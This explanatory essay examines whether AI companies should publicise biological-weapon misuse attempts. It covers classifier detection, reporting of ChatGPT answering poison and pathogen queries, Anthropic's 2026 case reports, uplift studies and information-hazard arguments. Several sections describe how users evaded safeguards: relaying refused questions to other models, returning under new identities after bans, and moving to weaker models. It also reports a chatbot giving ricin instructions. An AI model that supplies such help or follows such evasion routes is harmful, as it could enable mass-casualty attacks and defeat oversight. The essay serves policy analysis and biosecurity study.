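# Should AI Companies Publicise Attempts to Misuse Their Models for Biological Weapons?

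## What AI companies can detect and whom they can tell

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or toxin spread deliberately to do harm. An international treaty has banned countries from developing these weapons since 1975. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can now answer many biology questions at an expert level, so the companies that run them watch for users whose work could support a biological weapon. When a company finds such a user, it has to decide whether to tell the public, tell only governments and other companies, or say nothing.

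Opponents of publicising misuse attempts fear that it gives attackers ideas or helps them get around the safeguards. Supporters answer that nobody can prepare for a danger they never hear of. The dispute became much less hypothetical in September 2026, when Anthropic described several biological cases in a threat intelligence report, a company's published account of the misuse it has detected and stopped.

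A misuse attempt is any use of an AI model that the company judges could support serious harm, whether or not the company knows what the user intends. The term therefore includes use by both a terrorist and a virologist with a government grant whose project worries the company's reviewers.

### From a flagged message to a decision

Detection starts with a classifier, an automated filter that flags or blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes filters that check each message and draft answer, and some score how likely the text is to contain something harmful. Separate monitoring follows an account over time, because a person can split a dangerous project into questions that look harmless individually, or spread them over several accounts. Both methods make mistakes, and a filter set to catch more misuse also blocks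 more legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how the company handles flagged use. Its system blocks the answer and starts an automated review, and human reviewers step in where needed. Staff can suspend the account, investigate the user further and, in "egregious cases", notify the police. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* instead gives the company's test for notifying the police as an imminent and credible risk of harm, and adds that US law generally leaves that decision to the company. The two tests do not quite match, because a competent project that is years from a result could be egregious without posing an imminent risk.

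Investigators also try to work out who is behind an account, since one person may hold many. The conventional weapons chapter of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines "disrupted" as having banned every account the company could link to the actor. Even after a ban, a determined user can come back under a new identity.

The user is the first to learn that the company has noticed something, because he sees the refusal or ban. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outright refusals may push malicious users to vary their approach, making misuse harder to detect. It lists one experimental alternative, slowing down or degrading the answers without telling the user. However, an honest scientist could also get the degraded answers and believe them.

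An AI company sees only text and the account it came from. It does not see any laboratory the person may have, what they asked a rival's chatbot, or anything people do with open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers. A count of detected attempts includes only those the filters caught, so it can rise because there are more attackers or because the filters have improved.

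### What there is to tell, and to whom

Suppose a company has just banned a university researcher who spent a month planning work that could make a virus more dangerous. What it now holds falls into four kinds of content:

- **That attempts occur.** People try to use the company's models for work of this sort, and it stops some of them.
- **What happened in the case.** This takes in the general field of research, how far the work had got and how much the model helped.
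- **Who was involved.** The company may have a name, an institution and a country, with more or less confidence in each.
- **How the company detected it.** This means the signals that gave the user away, and also whatever the user tried that nearly worked.

An AI company could report a suspected misuse attempt to four audiences. Police and security agencies can search a building and may already know things about the user that the company doesn't. Other AI companies can check whether the user has moved to their models. Vetted researchers, who are outside specialists whose identity and purpose have been checked, can judge whether the company understood the biology correctly. The public includes attackers as well as voters and legislators who might want new rules.

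With four kinds of content and four audiences, a company has sixteen decisions to make about what to tell whom, and must also decide how much detail to give and when. Framing the choice as "secrecy or transparency" treats these as a single decision. A company could reasonably give the researcher's name to the police, withhold it from newspapers, and still publish the fact that such attempts occur. Anthropic did something like this in September 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that the company published outlines of its cases without institutions, countries or specific techniques, and shared findings with governments and other AI companies where it thought that appropriate.

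Graded disclosure means giving different audiences different amounts of detail about the same event. When a pupil has meningitis, for example, the school gives the health authority the child's name, sends classmates' parents a letter with advice, and gives the local paper a one-sentence statement. Schools and health authorities have a settled routine for this, but AI companies are still building theirs. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy law, commercial sensitivities and lack of trust between organisations among the obstacles.

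### The terms of the argument

Knowledge or equipment is dual use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a locksmith can use lock picks to help a tenant who has lost her keys, but a burglar can also use them to break in.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. For example, women's refuges keep their addresses secret because a violent husband could use the address to find his wife. An attention hazard is an information hazard in which publicity leads malicious people to an idea they would otherwise have neglected. Similarly, telling a small child not to push peas up his nose may give him the idea. A company that removes every technical detail from a published case removes much of the information hazard, but the headline alone may still draw attention to the idea.

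Deterrence by denial discourages an attempt by making it look unlikely to succeed, as a thick bicycle lock does. Deterrence by punishment relies on the attacker's fear of the consequences, as when drivers brake for a speed camera because they expect a fine. A thief deterred by a thick lock may steal another bicycle instead. Similarly, an AI user who is deterred or blocked may move to another model or source with weaker safeguards, which is called displacement.

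Security through obscurity means relying on an adversary not knowing how a defence works. A common example is hiding a spare key under a flowerpot, which keeps the house secure only as long as burglars do not think to look there.

### Why biology is a hard case

A user's intent is hard to judge from a request. In *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that users rarely ask a model outright for a biological weapon. They ask for specialised help with research that usually has a respectable purpose. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, says in OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’* that the information used to make a bioweapon can also be used to make an antidote or a vaccine. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a summary of a Wall Street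 Journal investigation, reports that even for alarming requests to several chatbots, people familiar with them could not tell whether the users wanted weapons or were testing what the chatbots would do.

The worst outcomes are also very large, because a virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker targeted. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives this as a main reason for singling out biology, and places the whole subject among risks of low probability and high impact. A run of cases in which nothing happened is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is small.

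Defences against biological threats take longer to develop than software repairs. A software firm that learns of a flaw can often send out a repair within days, whereas the first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was a record. Publishing a biological weakness may therefore help attackers for longer. But slow defences are also a reason to disclose, because they need early warning and someone has to persuade governments to pay for them.

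### How much the models help

The significance of a flagged conversation depends largely on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model compared with other available sources, such as a search engine. Biological attacks have been rare, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the common explanation that the few people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise and resources to do it. A model that supplied the expertise would weaken that protection. If a model added nothing to what a search engine provides, a flagged conversation would matter mostly as a clue to what the user wants.

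The models do very well in written tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that, on a test of this kind, leading experts scored about 22%, novices with an LLM scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices beat the experts but got much less out of the model than it could do by itself.

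Other written exercises had similar results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that models substantially improved novices' performance across eight sets of computer-based problems. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of the novices had little difficulty getting what they needed. The groups were small, with ten people who had no scientific background and 47 who did. Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using a Claude 4 model without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had fewer critical failures.

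Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, object that written tests leave out the manual skill and laboratory access needed to turn a plan into a weapon, and that companies publish too little about their scoring for outsiders to check it. They accept that companies withhold some details because of information hazards, but doubt that this is the whole reason, since companies also leave out harmless details such as the range of possible scores. Even so, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

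The best evidence from a real laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on their own on tasks that together model the production of a virus. The main measure, chosen in advance, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence.

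A difference of one person does not show that AI hindered its users, and it is only weak evidence that AI did not help them. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but nearly everyone failed, so the trial lost most of its statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Less strict measures tended to favour AI. Its users got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis devised afterwards that pooled all the tasks, the team estimated their advantage on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team judges that a large effect is unlikely and that there are signs of a modest one. That seems fair for the models and users in the trial.

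The models helped so little partly because they often gave bad advice, not only because participants lacked laboratory practice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think-tank RAND found frequent bad advice in the participants' transcripts, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models can be expected to give less of it. The trial also supplied a working laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

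No later randomised laboratory trial appears to have come out by early October 2026. For newer models, the public relies mostly on the developers' own assessments, which have changed. In June 2025 OpenAI expected its coming models to reach its "High" threshold, the point at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic training to create a biological or chemical threat. It rated GPT-5 as high-risk that summer and lowered the rating in the autumn, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Anthropic has become more concerned. In its September 2026 report, as quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*, Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research,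 but that for today's models "we cannot make that same assurance". That statement concerns trained scientists, so another trial with novices, however large, would not test it.

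## What OpenAI and Anthropic detected and disclosed in 2026

Within seven weeks in the summer of 2026, the public learned of biological misuse attempts at two of the largest AI companies. In July the Wall Street Journal revealed that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and that OpenAI had banned accounts without telling the police. These users had asked openly how to make things that kill people. In September Anthropic published its own account of a different kind of user, working scientists who had used Claude for research that could support a weapon but could also have led to medicines.

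### What people asked ChatGPT

The Journal published its investigation on 25 July 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Its reporters found that hundreds of users worldwide had sought instructions for biological weapons since OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, and that some received them. Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, reports that OpenAI employees thought a secondary-school pupil with a passion for biology could have followed some of the answers. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate" (the Journal, quoted in Pearl, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, 2026).

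The most alarming requests date from early 2026, according to Mediafax. Some users asked how to spread pathogens through the air, and one wanted to alter a virus so that an outbreak would resist the vaccine. Another asked how to make ricin, a highly toxic poison banned by international treaties, and received detailed instructions. According to one summary of the Journal's article, this user then declared an intention to kill their parents. In another summary, the user only "said something" about killing them. OpenAI banned all these accounts and did not alert the authorities.

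The public learned of the requests from the Journal, whose sources included current and former employees of the big AI companies. Pearl notes that the article does not fully explain how the requests were discovered, though it strongly implies that they came from real users, not testers.

It is less clear how much danger the answers created. Building a weapon takes much more than an accurate answer, and in the 2025 laboratory trial nearly every novice failed to complete the core tasks, with or without AI. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. He cites a report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, and says a good book on off-road riding would probably have helped them too.

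Hamza Chaudhry, who directs national security policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, is more worried. In comments reported by Antena 3, he says lone attackers with some university biology could already get help from a model with small, targeted attacks. A well-funded terrorist group could use a model as a student uses a supervisor, to find mistakes in a plan and explain why something failed. A book cannot do that, so Pearl's comparison works best for people who only want instructions.

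### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could harm people. She said it also tests every model before release and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. OpenAI said most of the requests concerned poisons. IBTimes UK reports that the company cited its threshold for involving the police, which is an imminent and credible risk of harm.

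Training a model to refuse does not guarantee that it will, and the model did not refuse in the conversations the Journal described. The point about poisons is more useful, because poisons do not spread from person to person, so a poisoner usually threatens far fewer people than someone who releases a contagious virus. But a poison can also be a biological weapon, as ricin is when someone spreads it deliberately. "Most" also leaves open how many of the other requests concerned contagious diseases, which matters most for the risk of a catastrophe.

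ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion requests a day, according to Antena 3, so hundreds of users in a year account for a tiny fraction of the total. OpenAI therefore depends on automated filters to find them. But a small team could read a few hundred conversations, so the volume of requests does not explain why the company referred none of these users to the police.

The threshold presumably explains this. Someone who asks how to make a deadly poison and mentions killing their parents might seem to meet it, but the same words could be a joke or a test of the chatbot. OpenAI has not said publicly how it weighed that case, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff judged the threat not credible or not imminent, or never assessed it.

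The imminence requirement is the more troublesome half of the test. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned an account in June 2025, after its systems flagged it for possible violent activity, but did not refer it to the police. Canadian police allege that the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. We can't know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. But eight months passed between the warning and the attack, and a biological weapon would probably take longer to prepare than a shooting. A company that reports only imminent threats may therefore stay silent for most of the time in which the police could act.

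Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a digest of an earlier Journal article, reports that OpenAI typically refers 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, a figure that covers violence of every kind. Some employees argued for more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

OpenAI broke no law by keeping quiet, although members of Congress have proposed bills that would require such reports. IBTimes UK reports the industry's argument that flexibility lets companies deal with threats without disrupting legitimate research. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's executives told staff that the models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers. That concern is a good reason to let a model answer difficult questions about disease, but it has little bearing on whether to call the police about someone who has asked for a poison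 and talked about killing relatives.

People also asked Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok similar questions. A Google spokesman said the company's safety team includes scientists who specialise in biological weapons and that it runs internal exercises to test its models. The Journal's numbers cover only ChatGPT, so they do not show that OpenAI had more of these users than its rivals, or that its rivals were quicker to call the police.

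### The five cases Anthropic published

Anthropic released its threat intelligence report on 10 September 2026. It runs to 154 pages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, and covers seven kinds of misuse, from online fraud to conventional weapons. The biology chapter describes five cases. Anthropic presents all the report's cases as the most notable and novel it has found, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse attempts.

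None of the five involves a user who said they wanted to hurt anybody. Anthropic argues that openly malicious users are often less sophisticated. It adds that some scientists may not know the purpose of their own work, citing Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilian scientists, but they intended to do the work at a military research institute.

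Investigators traced the request to an unofficial platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. When Claude refused a question, the platform could pass the question to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' locations, and informed government authorities and the other affected AI companies.

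The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and had changed it to send biology questions to more permissive models. The developer had presented this change as a fix for excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code for it. Claude also helped edit later papers from the chikungunya project, from which Anthropic infers that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. The ban took the operator some time and effort to get around and helped Anthropic learn more about the group, but it does not seem to have stopped the research.

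**The bird flu case.** Also in May, Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about highly pathogenic bird flu and how it adapts to mammals. These viruses kill roughly half of people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently between people. The research could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create one.

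Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that the uplift was limited, mainly clerical help with data analysis and some help devising and designing studies. The classifiers displaced the researcher to weaker models from the same company, which is a fairly good outcome from Anthropic's point of view. The researcher still got weeks of assistance, however, and the estimate of its value comes from Anthropic itself.

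**The orthopoxvirus case.** An account that appeared to belong to one person actually belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who sent and received tens of thousands of messages within days. One customer used Opus 5, a much more capable model, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application concerned how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. It was for a state-associated laboratory that said it had high-containment facilities.

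The classifier did not intervene, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would equally help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences. This makes the case in some ways more troubling than the chikungunya one, where the classifier blocked the original request.

The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One used Claude to compile a catalogue of venom molecules and build a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the same system could have produced substances that paralyse. The other researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme and used Claude to help write quarterly progress reports, asking it to keep the agents' identities vague.

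The classifier did little to impede either project. Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, a purpose that does not cover a new molecule that might become either a drug or a poison. Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from regions where it does not offer the service, so it did not have to settle whether the research was malicious. If the researchers had worked in a country that Anthropic serves, it would have needed another ground for a ban, and its description of the cases does not make clear what that would have been.

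### How common such cases are

Five selected cases cannot show how often such cases occur. The closest figure to a rate comes from Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, which found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic does not say how many had that potential or how much activity it searched.

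The result can support worries about both weapons and false alarms. Scientists in these countries routinely use Claude despite the ban, but most of what the search turned up was unobjectionable, even though Anthropic had started with the institutions that concerned it most. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that states of concern sponsor significant dual-use research, and that people in these projects routinely evade its controls. It does not take them as evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse.

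Such a search also requires the relevant records, which Anthropic had not kept for one group of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that had switched off the biological filters on contractors' conversations. It had also switched off logging, so flagged messages never reached a reviewer. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers and used Claude without these safeguards.

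To check for misuse, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

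That is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the testers, because a red-teaming job was the route Anthropic thought an attacker could have taken. A malicious tester's conversations would have been among the roughly 380 in the red-teaming group, most of which staff did not read.

### What Anthropic published and what it left out

Anthropic published a good deal about its users' actions but very little about who they were. The table sorts its disclosure choices by the four kinds of content a company holds after detecting a misuse attempt.

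| Kind of content | Published | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| That attempts occur | Five cases, and a total of about 35 research efforts from the 30-day search | The number of those efforts that raised concern |
| What happened in the case | The general field, the Claude models used in two cases, and how Claude helped | The techniques and most of the specific agents |
| Who was involved | Any apparent link to a state or military body | Names, institutions and countries |
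| How the company detected it | Whether the classifier stepped in, and in outline how users hid their location | Most of the signals that led investigators to the accounts |

Anthropic writes that it is withholding "the specific biological agents", but it names chikungunya and describes the bird flu research in some detail. It names the orthopoxviruses only as a group and does not identify the toxins. Anthropic does not explain why it treats these agents differently, though it may have reasoned that readers learn little from the name of a virus that virologists already study openly.

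Anthropic's stated reason for withholding details is to protect the people involved. They are working scientists, Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, and identifying them or their laboratories could put them at risk. This justifies leaving out names and institutions, and probably countries too where only a few laboratories do such work. It does not justify leaving out the techniques, which Anthropic presumably withheld as an information hazard.

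The document leaves out countries only in the biology cases. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reports that it places three conventional weapons cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Readers can also narrow down the countries in the biology cases, because Anthropic's terms bar use from only a small set of countries, including China, Iran and Russia, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*. The scientists would almost certainly recognise their own projects, and their employers might too, so leaving out the names mainly prevents strangers from identifying the scientists.

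Anthropic told governments and the affected AI companies about the chikungunya platform when it finished its investigation in May, but didn't tell the public until more than three months later. Three of the other cases also date from May, and Anthropic gives no date for the orthopoxvirus case. The delay may owe more to Anthropic's publishing schedule than to any judgement about biology, since it gathers cases into periodic reports and had issued earlier ones in March, August and November 2025. Waiting did benefit readers in one way, because they might never have learned how quickly the operator came back if Anthropic had announced the ban in May.

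Anthropic says it publishes because it believes it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services, and because it hopes other developers will recognise similar patterns on their own systems. It also argues that AI companies now see things that governments cannot. The researcher who wanted vague progress reports, for example, had to tell Claude about the work to get help with it. Anthropic argues that learning about such projects early gives governments time to respond with policy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement.

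Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, it is the first private company in any industry to publicly share evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The Journal's story about OpenAI does not contradict this, since journalists and their sources made those cases public. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked the claim against the records of companies in other industries, such as those that sell synthetic DNA.

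### How people reacted

Two of the first experts to comment, who had both reviewed the report before its release, took it as evidence of something worse than Anthropic had alleged. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz that the cases were chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. He wants companies to let only trusted researchers use models with this level of biological skill. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, saw real-world evidence that "bad actors" were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

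Anthropic's Jacob Klein was more careful in the same article. He called gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning, but said of the chikungunya work: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Military institutes also develop vaccines, partly because soldiers catch tropical diseases. If Weber saw only what Anthropic published, his description goes beyond the evidence. He may still be right about the sponsors, and he has more experience of weapons programmes than almost anyone at an AI company.

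The Washington Examiner began its article by describing researchers who "used the company's artificial intelligence models to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had taken care not to allege. Volz's article and McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, gave Anthropic too much credit by using "blocked" in their headlines. The word fits the original chikungunya request but fits the orthopoxvirus application poorly, because Claude wrote the whole application.

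The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that Anthropic stepped in voluntarily and that no law required it to. She also sees gaps in the screening of DNA orders and in federal rules on risky research, which AI companies cannot fix. Her point about the law applies equally to OpenAI, since both companies were free to choose whether to disclose what their users had done.

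## The case for keeping misuse attempts secret

A critic of Anthropic's September report can accept that it contained no recipe for a weapon and still think the company should have kept the five cases secret. The fullest arguments for this view come from biosecurity, where scientists have debated for decades what is safe to publish.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) classifies the ways true information can do harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be hazardous if a capable person can work out the details, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Drawing attention to ideas or data can create an attention hazard even if they are already public. Bostrom also lists template hazards, in which people copy an example, and evocation hazards, in which a vivid account stirs feelings that dry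 prose would not.

A company that cuts the techniques out of a case study deals with the data hazard, which is the risk from specific details. If it names the line of research, it may still leave the idea hazard, which is the risk from the general idea. Bostrom only catalogues these harms, and says he has not weighed them against the benefits of information. The case for secrecy therefore needs further premises to show that a company should withhold information because it could do harm.

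### Publication cannot be undone

A company can publish a case later if it stays silent now, but it cannot undo publication, so it should wait if it does not know how much harm publishing would do. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out this asymmetry in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* when discussing what AI companies should reveal about their research. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) add in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that doubt about how dangerous information is should usually make people more cautious, because underestimating the danger is worse than overestimating it.

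The premise that silence can be reversed is weak, because even if a company publishes later, others will have lost months they would have spent preparing.

Because one release is enough, the risk of a harmful release also grows with the number of people who can publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who hold the same secret and all want what is best for everyone. Each person releases the secret if they judge that this would do more good than harm. If release would do more harm than good, and each person independently has a probability *p* of misjudging this, the chance that at least one of *N* people releases the secret is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

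In their example, release has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly choose release about 16% of the time. If each person's chance of error stays the same, the chance that at least one of them chooses release rises to about 50% with four people and about 82% with ten.

AI companies are in roughly this position. Anthropic told other companies about the chikungunya platform, so several firms knew about the same users, as presumably did some employees at each. Employees of the big AI companies were among the Wall Street Journal's sources in July. People at these firms would not judge fully independently, since they read the same research and consult some of the same experts, so the chance of release would grow more slowly than the formula implies.

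Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this situation should hold a vote, defer to an existing authority, or demand stronger reasons before acting alone. They concede that this advice might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret US government history of the Vietnam War. They add that the curse works in reverse when any one person can block a decision. If a company's lawyers, biologists and executives can each veto a threat report, it may suppress reports it ought to publish. The model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, but a company with a reputation to protect has other reasons to keep quiet.

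### One reader may be enough

A misuse story that makes the news reaches millions of people. A very small number of them may want to kill on a large scale, and a contagious pathogen could allow one person to do it. Most other readers gain little from the details, so the argument is that even a small chance of helping a would-be attacker outweighs what everyone else learns.

Publishing an account of a misuse attempt can be risky even if nearly all its readers are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million is willing to attempt an attack and would get useful help from the account. If ten million people chosen at random read it, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is about 63%.

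The illustration assumes that the report helps the attacker, which depends on who the attacker is. Lewis and colleagues argue that sharing an easily made discovery is fairly safe when the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, because they probably know it already. Publicising it can be risky when the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, since many of them would never have made the discovery on their own.

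For contagious diseases, the people who would learn most from a news story are also the least able to act on it, as the 2025 laboratory trial suggests. This weakens the case for secrecy, but it will do so less as AI models improve. Lewis and colleagues note that information is especially hazardous when it can replace some other resource an attacker lacks. If a model could supply most of the missing skill, having the right idea would matter more than it does now.

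The argument for secrecy also depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. Lewis and colleagues set a higher bar for publishing research that might help someone make smallpox resistant to vaccines than for publishing work on a toxin, which they think could be used for terrorism but would not threaten civilisation. Two of Anthropic's five cases concerned venoms and toxins, and in those cases the fear that a single reader might misuse the information is a much weaker reason for secrecy.

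### What attackers could learn from a report

There are many ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for one that would work. A published misuse attempt shows which lines of research trained scientists thought worth their time, which could help an attacker choose a project. It also shows which of them the company noticed, which could help the attacker avoid getting caught. Bostrom concludes from this that defenders' discussions become more useful to an enemy as they concentrate better on the worst weaknesses.

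Lewis and colleagues write that when Western countries publicly renounced germ warfare in the Geneva Protocol, before the Second World War, Japan took this as a sign that they thought such weapons were useful and started its own programme. They add that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start one too.

Information about how a company detects misuse is more worrying than information about diseases as weapons. An attacker today hardly needs a treaty or a threat report to learn that diseases can be weapons, and a scientist's interest in a virus does not show that it would make a good one. But Anthropic reported that its classifier had let through an entire grant application, and explained why, and an attacker could learn something from that. Hiding the failure would not repair the classifier, though, and cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle that a system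 should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Anthropic also published only a selection of its cases, so attackers cannot safely assume that it failed to detect whatever it left out.

### Harm to suspects and investigations

An AI company may misjudge what a user intends. Publicity can identify an innocent scientist even if the company withholds the name, and a suspicion of making biological weapons is very hard to dispel. Publicity can also warn a suspect's associates while the police are still gathering evidence. A company should therefore not publicise a case while either danger remains.

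After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the US attorney general publicly called the scientist Steven Hatfill a "person of interest". The government later cleared him and settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million. Bostrom and colleagues give a similar example, in which the name of a murder suspect whom the police have not yet charged becomes public if just one newspaper decides that people should know it.

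The risk of tipping off suspects is the easiest argument for secrecy to accept, but it justifies less secrecy than it first appears to. A company can leave out identifying details, and most investigations eventually end. The suspect already knows about the ban, so silence mainly keeps other people in the group, and anyone the company is still watching, from finding out.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Critics feared the genetic sequences of the modified viruses would make it much easier to create a dangerous strain. Supporters replied that scientists monitoring bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for.

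The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, at first objected to publishing the details of how the scientists had engineered the virus, as the American broadcaster PRI (2016) reports. It was willing to let the journals print the general findings, which Fouchier had already announced.

Publishing the papers without the methods was difficult. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that US policy since 1985 had allowed only open publication or classification. Classification was impractical because the scientists had worked in unclassified laboratories. The Dutch government tried to use export controls. The board eventually reconsidered, and the two papers appeared in full in May and June 2012. Flu researchers had agreed to stop experiments of this kind, and did not resume them until early 2013.

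Nobody withheld anything permanently, but scientists monitoring the virus had to wait some months for the full list of mutations, and the dispute brought the research far more publicity than two technical papers would normally get. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public row over whether to release something can show attackers which approaches experts consider dangerous. No known attack has drawn on the papers since, though that is only weak evidence that publication was safe.

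A supporter of secrecy can fairly object that the board tried to keep a secret after Fouchier had told a conference about it. Lewis and colleagues recommend making such decisions before the research begins. An AI company has a better chance of keeping a misuse attempt secret, because it can often decide what to do before anyone else hears of the attempt.

### The missing botulinum sequence

The other precedent is a better test because the scientists did keep their secret for a while. In October 2013 a team led by Stephen Arnon at California's public health department announced the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than forty years. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known. The team had found the new type in a sample from a sick baby and reported that no available antitoxin worked against it.

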